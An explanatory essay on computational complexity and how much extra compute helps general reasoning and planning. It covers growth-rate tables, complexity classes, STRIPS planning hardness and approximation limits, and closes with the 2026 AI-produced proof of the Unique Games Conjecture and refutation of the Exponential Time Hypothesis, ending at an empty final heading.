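# The computational cost of general problem solving and how much extra computing power can buy

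## How an algorithm's cost determines what extra compute buys

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. The resource it usually measures is compute, the number of elementary operations (additions, comparisons, memory reads) that a calculation takes. The theory dates from the 1960s and deals mostly with well-defined tasks such as sorting, routing and logic puzzles. It also bears on the less precise question of how much better a machine that could reason about anything would get with a thousand times more compute. Answers range from "hardly at all" to "beyond recognition", and part of the disagreement is about how quickly the required compute grows as problems get larger.

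### Problems, instances and running time

*Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), a classic textbook on hard problems, defines a problem as a general question with open parameters and an instance as that question with the parameters filled in. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The book's sample instance has four cities, and its shortest tour has length 27. Input size, written n, is the amount of data needed to describe an instance. Strictly, this is the number of symbols, which is 32 for the four-city instance in the book's notation, but most people count something more convenient, such as cities, records in a list or variables in a formula.

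The running time T(n) is the number of operations an algorithm needs on an instance of size n. Big-O notation describes only how T(n) grows. T(n) is O(g(n)) if, for some constant c, T(n) ≤ c·g(n) once n is large enough. A program that takes 3n² + 50n + 1,000 operations is O(n²), because 4n² exceeds that count for every n ≥ 66.

Big-O notation leaves out the constant factor, which can determine whether an algorithm is usable. Garey and Johnson mention a running time of 10⁹⁹·n², which is O(n²) but would never finish. An exponential algorithm can also be faster than a polynomial one on small inputs. At one microsecond per operation and n = 20, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ operations finishes in about a second, while one that takes n⁵ needs 3.2 seconds. At n = 60, the n⁵ algorithm needs 13 minutes and the 2ⁿ algorithm needs 366 centuries. In current research too, an algorithm with a better growth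 rate may not be faster in practice. In October 2026, an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this algorithm will never beat the solvers engineers already use.

### A thousand times more compute

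If an algorithm takes T(n) operations on an instance of size n, the largest instance a machine can solve with C operations is the one for which T(n) = C. Its size is therefore given by the inverse of the running time, n = T⁻¹(C). The textbook section *Growth rates* gives a simple example. If sorting time grew in proportion to the number of records, a machine ten times faster would sort 100,000 records in the time the old one took to sort 10,000.

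With 1,000 times the compute, the new size n′ satisfies T(n′) = 1,000·T(n). If T(n) = c·nᵏ, then n′ = 1,000^(1/k)·n. If T(n) = c·2ⁿ, then n′ = n + log₂(1,000), or about n + 10. The constant c cancels in both cases. Multiplying the compute therefore multiplies the size when T(n) is polynomial, but only adds to it when T(n) is exponential. Garey and Johnson printed a table of such gains in 1979. The version below adds two more growth rates and a second thousandfold increase on top of the first.

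| Running time | 1,000 times more compute | 1,000,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 31.6 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| n⁵ | 4 times larger | 15.8 times larger |
| 2^(√n), starting at n = 10,000 | n rises to about 12,100 | n rises to about 14,400 |
| (4/3)ⁿ | 24 more units | 48 more units |
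| 2ⁿ | 10 more units | 20 more units |
| 3ⁿ | 6 more units | 13 more units |

The 2^(√n) row is a subexponential cost, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential. A thousandfold increase in compute raises √n by about 10. Starting from n = 10,000, √n rises from 100 to about 110, so n rises to roughly 12,100, a gain of 21 percent. Starting from n = 1,000,000, the same increase adds about 20,000 units, a larger absolute gain but an increase of only 2 percent.

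The lower rows of the table correspond to real problems. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ time, so a thousand times more compute guarantees an exact answer for about ten more cities. The (4/3)ⁿ row belongs to a method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true, where the formula is a list of three-term clauses. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) describes a method that starts from a random assignment, finds a clause the assignment violates, flips one of that clause's variables at random, and repeats this for 3n steps. It then restarts from a new random assignment, about (4/3)ⁿ times in all, up to a polynomial factor. Trying every assignment would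 take roughly 2ⁿ time, so the better method lets a thousandfold increase in compute handle about 24 more variables instead of 10.

Each row describes an algorithm, and a faster algorithm for the same problem may exist. For example, theorists widely believed that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, could have an exponent below 2. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought it down to 1.9992. This overturns a conjecture but makes almost no practical difference, since a thousand times more compute now handles a list 31.67 times longer instead of 31.62. The improvement for matrix multiplication is larger. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists an OpenAI proof that an exponent as close as you like to 2.25 is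 enough. With that exponent, a thousand times more compute handles matrices about 21 times larger instead of 10, provided the constant factor is small enough for the algorithm to be usable.

### Effective compute

Making an algorithm's constant factor 1,000 times smaller has the same effect as using a machine 1,000 times larger. This is the reasoning behind effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective compute behind AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. All three factors are uncertain, but if the estimate is about right, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years.

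By the table's figures, as long as that tenfold annual growth in compute lasted, an algorithm that takes n² steps could solve instances 3.2 times larger each year. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, the same exponential growth in compute would increase the instance size only linearly, by 3.3 units a year.

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on computing power. This works when the algorithm saves a constant factor, but not when its running time grows at a different rate, because the multiplier then depends on the size of the instance. Cutting the running time from 2ⁿ to (4/3)ⁿ speeds it up by a factor of 1.5ⁿ, which is about 640 million at n = 50 and 4 × 10¹⁷ at n = 100. The threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use comes partly from studies of how much compute it takes to match a fixed score, set by the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. The estimate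 might well have been different for a harder target.

### The worst case and the usual case

Instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Complexity theorists usually let T(n) stand for the worst case, the most time the algorithm needs on any instance of size n. A worst-case cost of 2ⁿ means only that at least one instance of each size takes that long. The average case is the mean running time over some probability distribution of instances. It depends on the distribution chosen, which is one reason theorists prefer the worst case.

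An algorithm's worst-case running time can be much longer than its usual running time. The simplex algorithm for linear programming, a standard tool for planning production and transport, takes exponential time in the worst case, but Garey and Johnson credit it with an impressive record of running quickly. Quicksort has a slower worst case than merge sort but is usually faster. Solvers for logical formulas also often finish quickly, though Vassilevska Williams and Williams warn that some instances from practice still take them exponential time. Garey and Johnson complained in 1979 that they knew of no method for predicting which exponential-time algorithms would be fast in practice. The lower rows of the table therefore give guarantees for the hardest instances but are poor predictors of how long a particular user's instance will take.

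### Complexity classes

Theorists group problems by the resources that the best possible algorithm needs. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning a running time bounded by a fixed power of n. One example is whether a road map has a route between two towns shorter than 100 kilometres. Polynomial time is a good dividing line because the set of problems solvable in polynomial time stays the same across a very wide range of computer designs. Princeton's *Intractability*, an online textbook chapter, traces this justification to Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in the 1960s. The exponent, however, can change with the design. Garey and Johnson give a case in which moving a program from an ordinary random-access machine to a one-tape Turing machine can cube its running time, so the gains in the table assume that the extra compute is of the same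 kind as the old.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. Finding such a selection may take very long, but checking one only requires addition. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Finding the shortest travelling salesman tour is NP-hard. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are called NP-complete, and 3-SAT is the textbook example. Stephen Cook started this line of work in 1971 by proving that every problem in NP can be translated, in polynomial time, into a question about whether a logical formula can be true.

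PSPACE, a wider class still, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In one example, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, the first trying to make it true and the second trying to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the first player has a strategy that always wins. Such a strategy must include a response to every move the opponent could make, so it may be far too long to write down and check. Finding a winning strategy in a board game is a problem of the same form.

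P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE, but nobody has proved that any two of the three differ. The most famous of these open questions is P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was open when Fortnow surveyed it in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (2009), and it remains open. AI systems settled many other open problems in 2026, but Fortnow judged in October that none of those results brought P versus NP closer to being resolved.

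### From compute to consequences

The table shows only how compute affects the size of problem a machine can solve, which is a narrower question than the one about the reasoning machine. A second link runs from problem size to performance on a task, and a third from performance to effects in the world. People often treat the three links as one, but each needs its own evidence. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* separates them in an argument it goes on to reject, which holds that hard problems let the best agent solve only slightly larger instances, that these bring only slightly greater rewards, and that such rewards have only small long-term consequences.

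When a solution is already close to optimal, extra compute can improve it only slightly, even if the problem is very hard to solve exactly. By 2007, researchers working on routing had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Finding a tour of that size and proving it optimal might take a huge amount of compute, and would shorten the trip by less than a twentieth of a percent.

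In the third link, a small improvement can instead produce a large gain. A shipping company with a 3 percent profit margin raises its profit by about a third if it cuts its costs by 1 percent. For chess, the essay compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game. If one ignores draws and treats that score as the chance of winning a game, the program wins a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. Small advantages add up over many rounds, and they matter more when the winner takes most of the prize. Both examples involve competition, though, and without it a slightly better answer may be worth only slightly more.

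### Modest, linear or explosive

How much extra compute appears to buy depends on the units used to measure capability. Genewein and colleagues contrast two possibilities. In one, each equal step in capability requires exponentially more effective compute, and progress is slow. In the other, capability grows in proportion to effective compute and therefore exponentially over time. The same machine can fit both descriptions. Given a thousand times more compute, a machine running a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle only 10 more variables, but it searches a thousand times more possibilities. Similarly, when a chess player's rating lead grows steadily, the odds in their favor grow exponentially. A lead of 476 points corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1, and twice that lead to about 240 to 1.

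We can name a unit of performance for chess or 3-SAT, but intelligence has no agreed unit. The most general proposal is probably the Legg-Hutter score, which defines intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer can calculate it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence above the human level with a finite set of tests as an unsolved problem. A claim that returns to intelligence are "diminishing" is hard to assess until its author specifies the measure, such as variables solved, errors avoided, rating points gained or hours of expert work replaced.

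The table describes a single increase in budget, which moves the machine along its cost curve once. In a feedback loop, the improved machine helps design better algorithms or chips, these add effective compute, and the next machine starts from a higher point. The gains can still level off. If the first round doubles effective compute and every later round brings half as many doublings as the one before, the total gain never exceeds a factor of four. If the growth rate instead rises with each gain, the result is what Genewein and colleagues call hyperbolic growth, which is faster than any exponential until some physical or economic limit stops it. Which of these happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and that is a separate cost curve, with improvement as the quantity measured.

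## Theorems about the hardest cases of reasoning and planning

### Gödel's letter

On 20 March 1956, before complexity theory existed, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how much computation reasoning requires. The letter, Gödel (1956), *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, describes a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic, a standard language for mathematical statements, and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. Gödel wrote Ψ(F, n) for the number of steps this takes and defined φ(n) as the maximum of Ψ(F, n) over all formulas F. He asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

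Without the limit on length, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it has a proof, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. With the limit, a machine can try every string of n symbols, but this is far too slow because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50ⁿ strings, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ for n = 1,000. If φ(n) grew like kn², with k a modest constant, a machine would need only about k million steps for the same n.

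Gödel thought that if φ(n) grew like kn or kn², the consequences would be "of the greatest significance". A machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If n were set high enough and the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. A 100-page proof with 3,000 symbols per page has 300,000 symbols. If φ(n) were n², a computer doing a billion steps per second would need 90 seconds to find out whether a proof of that length exists. With a thousand times more compute, it could handle proofs 32 times longer, whereas an exhaustive search could handle proofs less than two symbols longer.

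Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible. The only lower bound he could see was φ(n) ≥ kn, and he knew of other finite problems where a clever method cuts N trials to about log N steps. He wondered whether testing a number for primality was another. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it was in 2004, when they published a polynomial-time test. In *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, Urquhart (2010) regards the letter's question as the first formulation of P versus NP, and says the letter came to light only around 1989. By then, Cook's 1971 work had already made the same question central to the field.

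Finding a proof of n symbols is a problem in NP (provided n counts towards the input size), because a proof is easy to check line by line. It is also at least as hard as SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The statement "this formula can be made true" has a short proof whenever a suitable assignment exists, since one can write the assignment down and verify it, and it has no proof otherwise. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's linear lower bound and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. If P = NP, φ(n) is therefore at most a polynomial, though its exponent may be much larger than 2. If P ≠ NP, φ(n) grows faster than every polynomial.

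### Planning

A general reasoner also has to choose actions. The standard formal model is STRIPS planning, which describes a state of the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. Each operator, or action, has preconditions that must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions that it makes true or false. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of operators leads from a given initial state to a given goal.

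Planning would be an ordinary route-finding problem if the input were a full map of the states and the moves between them. Helmert (2009) points out in *AI Planning* that planning takes time polynomial in the size of that map. But the input is a short description that defines the map, and 100 true-or-false conditions already give 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

A plan can also be far longer than the description of the task. For example, a task might have 60 conditions that all start false and must all be made true. Operator k applies only when condition k is false and all the lower-numbered ones are true, and it makes condition k true and the lower-numbered ones false. These operators count upwards in binary. Exactly one of them applies at each point before the goal, so the shortest plan has 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps, and a machine executing a billion steps per second would need 36 years to finish.

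*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem there. It is in PSPACE because it can be solved with little memory. To check whether a plan of at most N steps connects two states, an algorithm tries every possible midpoint and repeats the procedure on each half. Each halving adds one midpoint to remember. For a problem with 4,000 conditions, the algorithm stores at most 4,000 midpoints of 4,000 bits each, or about 2 megabytes, although the running time is astronomical.

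### Turning a computer into a planning task

The other half of the proof is a reduction, a translation of one problem into another, which shows why generality requires so much computation. *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) starts from any Turing machine that uses a polynomial amount of memory. A Turing machine is a simple model computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. Suppose the machine has 10 internal states, 3 tape symbols and 1,001 usable cells.

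The planning task needs one condition for each internal state ("the machine is in state q"), one for each position of the head, including one position beyond each end of the tape, and one for each combination of cell and symbol ("cell i contains a"). This makes 10 + 1,003 + 3,003 = 4,016 conditions. The conditions that are true at the start describe the machine's starting state, head position and tape, with the input written on the tape.

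Each rule of the machine has the form "in state q, reading symbol a, write a′, move the head one cell and go to state q′". The translation turns each rule into one operator per cell. The operator for cell i requires the machine to be in state q, the head to be at cell i and cell i to contain a. Its effects remove those three conditions and add the ones that describe the machine after the step. With at most 30 rules and 1,001 cells, there are at most 30,030 operators. The goal is for the machine to be in its accepting state, in which it answers yes.

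At every point, at most one operator applies, the one that matches the machine's next step. Any plan must therefore reproduce the machine's computation, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The machine has more than 10⁴⁸¹ possible configurations, but the planning task that describes it fits in a fairly small file.

A planner that can solve every STRIPS task can therefore predict the result of every computation that fits in polynomial memory, including exhaustive searches and programs designed to have no shortcut. Someone who only wants to schedule deliveries doesn't need to solve such tasks, but the planning language can express them, so they count towards the worst case.

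Planning often remains hard even when the language for describing problems is restricted. Bylander found that it is still PSPACE-complete when every operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions. If operators can make conditions true but never false, the problem is NP-complete. It becomes polynomial only under severe restrictions, such as allowing operators no preconditions at all. Bylander also showed that planning with one precondition and one postcondition is NP-hard. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), published 32 years later, still gives only partial results on that case.

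### Uncertainty and opponents

STRIPS assumes that the planner knows the initial state and the exact effect of every action. Helmert and Röger list the complexity of planning without those assumptions. If actions can have several outcomes and the planner sees which one occurred, planning is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input size n. If the planner sees only part of the result, planning is complete for 2-EXPTIME, where the exponent is itself exponential. With a running time of 2^(2ⁿ), going from n = 10 to n = 11 multiplies the running time by 2¹⁰²⁴, while a thousandfold increase in compute is a factor of only about 2¹⁰.

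Adding probabilities can make the planning problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability when the agent has no fixed time limit and only probabilistic information about the state of the world. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, so a planner that tracks only which states are possible has at most 2^(2ⁿ) different states of knowledge. An algorithm can in principle work through all of these, whereas a planner that tracks probabilities has infinitely many possible states of knowledge.

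Planning is also harder against an opponent. Chess on the usual board has a fixed size, so theorists generalise it to an n-by-n board with more pieces and drop the rules that limit the length of a game. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the result stated in the title of their paper, *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and so is generalised checkers, as *Complexity of Large Variants* notes.

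Generalised chess is hard because its positions, like STRIPS operators, can encode arbitrary computations. The number of possible moves does not explain the difficulty. Fraenkel compares chess with nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. Even a moderately sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, yet a player can find a winning move with a little binary arithmetic.

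### Which bounds are proven

Some of these results rule out a fast algorithm outright, while others do so only if an unproven conjecture is true.

| Task | Complexity | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, and finding a proof of n symbols | NP-complete | None if P ≠ NP |
| STRIPS planning | PSPACE-complete | None if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Planning with several possible outcomes, fully observed | EXPTIME-complete | None, by proof |
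| Chess on an n-by-n board | EXPTIME-complete | None, by proof |
| Planning with several possible outcomes, partly observed | 2-EXPTIME-complete | None, by proof |
| Probabilistic planning, partly observed, no time limit | Undecidable | No algorithm at any speed |

The entries marked "by proof" rely on the time hierarchy theorem, the theorem that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, some problem is solvable in n³ steps but not in n², and another is solvable in 2ⁿ steps but not in polynomial time. The proof method, diagonalization, uses a program D that takes the text of any program M as input, runs M on that text up to a time limit, and returns the opposite of M's answer. If some program that always finishes within the limit gave the same answers as D, then on its own text it would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which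 is impossible. So no program can match D within the limit, though D itself needs only somewhat more time.

Every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into a position in generalised chess. A polynomial-time algorithm for generalised chess would therefore solve all of them in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. No such algorithm could exist even if P equalled NP.

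Nobody has found an argument of this kind that separates P from NP or from PSPACE. P ≠ PSPACE is the safer assumption because it follows from P ≠ NP and could be true even if P = NP. In that case, SAT would be solvable in polynomial time but STRIPS planning would not.

The assumption P ≠ NP is also weaker than people often suppose. It rules out a polynomial algorithm for SAT but leaves room for a subexponential one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger and also unproven assumption, rules out a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. By the figures in the previous section, whether an algorithm is exponential or subexponential can determine whether extra computing power adds ten variables or thousands.

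### Settling for approximate answers

People rarely need the best possible plan. In the blocks world, a classic test problem for planners, a robot rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. Finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard, but finding one at most twice as long is easy. The robot puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once.

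Even an undecidable problem can sometimes be solved approximately. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 point per step, and each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Whether some policy scores above an exact threshold is undecidable. But the steps after the first 66 add less than 0.01 points in total, so the agent can come within 0.01 of the best possible score by planning 66 steps ahead.

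Neither trick helps when finding any plan at all is hard, because a nearly complete plan may be worthless. Even when solutions can be better or worse by degree, approximation may help only up to a point. A random assignment makes seven-eighths of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula true on average, because a clause with three terms is false in only one of eight cases. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas that can be made entirely true. His proof builds on the PCP theorem of the 1990s, which showed how to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols will probably notice an error.

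Max-Cut is the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that always achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum. The best hardness result, according to *An Exposition of Dinur-Khot-Kindler-Minzer-Safra's Proof*, applied only above 0.941. For a long time, nobody knew whether an algorithm could guarantee a fraction between these two figures.

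The Goemans–Williamson algorithm first solves an easier problem, called a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces each point's choice of group with an arrow in a high-dimensional space and arranges the arrows so that linked points face away from each other as far as possible. A random plane through the origin then splits the arrows into two groups. Two linked arrows at an angle θ land on opposite sides with probability θ/180°, while their link adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation's total. The ratio of the probability to this amount is smallest near 134°, where it is about 0.742/0.845, or 0.878.

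### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about unique games that would explain why progress on Max-Cut had stopped there. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines a unique game as a network whose points are split into two sides, with links only between the sides. Each point needs a label from a fixed list, and each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. For example, if the labels are the numbers 0 to 11, a rule might require one point's label to be three more than its neighbour's, wrapping around from 11 to 0. The aim is to choose labels that satisfy as many of these rules as possible.

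Checking whether some labelling satisfies every link is easy. Once you label one point, the rules determine its neighbours' labels, then their neighbours' labels, and so on, so you only have to try the 12 possible labels for the first point. But if the best labelling breaks even 1 percent of the links, this method can fail, because following a broken link gives the next point a wrong label, and that error carries over to the points labelled after it. Khot conjectured that in such cases it is NP-hard to find a labelling that satisfies even a tiny fraction of the links.

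An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and on 6 October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release containing the proof. For every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the theorem in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas to unique games with a fixed list of labels. A formula that can be made true becomes a game in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the links, while any other formula becomes a game in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, an algorithm that could tell games where at least 99 percent of the links can be satisfied from games where at most 1 percent can be would solve 3-SAT.

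The proof comes with a formalization in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Xie (2026) writes in *What the Machine Invented* that the formalization covers the full statement in 475 files and includes a new formal proof of the PCP theorem. The proof's main new idea is a way to encode labels in a much larger space and test the code with random noise. In outline, the noise almost never changes the label that a correct encoding stands for, while any encoding that passes the test has enough structure to yield a label. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that many complexity theorists had doubted the conjecture.

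Quanta Magazine (2018) explained that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would identify the best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as the seating preferences of wedding guests. "Best" here means the polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees the largest fraction of the optimum, assuming P ≠ NP. Aaronson notes that, if the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard for a long list of optimisation problems.

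Max-Cut is one of them. The same group of OpenAI papers also contains proofs that do not rely on unique games. One shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut. Another concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. A simple method repeatedly picks a link that no chosen point touches and adds both its ends. Any solution must contain at least one end of each link picked, so the method never uses more than twice the minimum. The new proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

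If P ≠ NP, these ceilings apply to every polynomial-time algorithm. A thousand times more compute lets such an algorithm handle larger networks, but with the same guarantee. Guaranteeing 0.9 of the maximum cut on every network would take computing time that grows faster than any polynomial.

### Typical instances and single instances

Gödel's φ(n) is the number of steps needed for the hardest formula, and the formulas that interest mathematicians may be much easier. Similarly, nearly satisfiable unique games are usually easy to approximate on a large, randomly chosen network. *Unique Games a Three Act Play* (2010), a blog post, describes a polynomial-time algorithm by Konstantin and Yury Makarychev that approximates such games well on expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks, and most large networks are expanders.

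Bylander used the worst case to argue for giving up generality. He reasoned that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so a theory of intelligence should not depend on them. He acknowledged that heuristics might solve most instances efficiently, but he looked for restricted kinds of planning in which every instance is easy. On either approach, a capable planner need not solve every instance of the general planning problem, which is the task the PSPACE theorem covers.

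A lower bound may also be too small to matter at practical input sizes. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* makes this point about bounds of the form cⁿ with c only slightly above 1. If c is 1.001, the bound is below 3 steps at n = 1,000 and reaches 10¹⁵ only around n = 34,600. The Unique Games theorem is a more extreme case. It translates a formula of size n into a game of size roughly n^D, and Xie describes the exponent D as "tower-like", meaning that it grows like a stack of repeated exponentials as the allowed error shrinks. Even if D were only 100, a formula of size 10 would become a game of size 10¹⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore compatible with the subexponential algorithm for unique games that Arora, Barak and Steurer had already found. It also gives no useful lower bound on the computation needed to solve any game small enough to store.

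A growth rate has no meaning for a single instance. Ordinary chess has one starting position, which is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so one of three trivial programs prints the right answer immediately. The theorem about n-by-n boards can't be used to estimate how much computation it would take to find out which one. Fraenkel raises the possibility that chess has an easy strategy that nobody has found.

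Worst-case hardness also doesn't show that a particular mathematical question is hard. Finding proofs of bounded length is NP-complete, yet OpenAI's model found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI estimates that the average result in the same release took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

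## The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Theorists relied on it until AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026.

### The hypothesis and its strong form

ETH states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Because c could be tiny, even an algorithm that runs in 2^(n/1,000) steps would have been compatible with ETH. With that algorithm, a thousand times more compute would be enough to solve formulas with about 10,000 more variables. Refuting ETH requires showing that for every c > 0, however small, some algorithm solves 3-SAT within 2^(cn) steps.

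Impagliazzo and Paturi's Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about k-SAT, in which each clause has up to k terms. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under SETH, the possible saving over trying all 2ⁿ assignments shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

### Why so many results assumed it

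When theorists translate 3-SAT into another problem, P ≠ NP rules out only a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. ETH gave much sharper lower bounds on running time, which depended on how much the translation enlarged the formula.

The standard translation from 3-SAT to Vertex Cover turns a formula with a total of s variables and clauses into a network with about s points. A subexponential algorithm for Vertex Cover would therefore give one for 3-SAT, which ETH ruled out. The translation to Hamiltonian Cycle on planar networks, where the task is to find a round trip that visits every point once and no links cross, produces about s² points. For that problem, ETH ruled out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of points.

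A formula with n variables can have around n³ clauses, which makes s much larger than n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane removed this obstacle with the sparsification lemma. For any ε > 0, the lemma splits a formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with a limited number of clauses per variable.

Researchers could use ETH to decide when to stop looking for a better algorithm. One can find k people who all know each other among n people by trying every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. Under ETH, no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than k, a result listed in Fortnow's October post on Computational Complexity. They could use SETH in the same way for problems that are already fairly easy. For example, it implied that computing the edit distance between two texts, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, takes time close to the square of their length.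 *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of published lower bounds assumed ETH.

### The record before October 2026

The best 3-SAT algorithms had improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer reached about 1.618ⁿ steps. A 1998 algorithm named PPSZ after its four inventors reached about 1.308ⁿ for formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment. PPSZ goes through the variables in random order and sets each one by a simple deduction if possible, or by a coin flip otherwise.

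Timon Hertli proved in 2011 that the same bound applies to all 3-SAT formulas. By July 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, further work had lowered the bound to 1.307032ⁿ. A thousand times more compute lets the 1985 algorithm handle 14 more variables. The gain is 25.7 variables for an algorithm that runs in 1.308ⁿ time and 25.8 for one that runs in 1.307ⁿ.

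This could reflect the limits of one method rather than a natural limit. In 2020 Dominik Scheder and Navid Talebanfard proved that algorithms in the style of PPSZ can't go much lower, but their result doesn't rule out improvements from a different method.

### The two refutations

OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Both companies credit internal AI models. According to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

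For every fixed k, both algorithms solve k-SAT in

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, leaving aside a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n factor disappears.

Both companies also released proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. OpenAI has arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to study the proof.

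Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes Kintali's, which gives, for every ε > 0, a separate algorithm that runs in about 2^(εn) steps. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass's statement that the main ideas were their own and that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

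### How OpenAI's algorithm works

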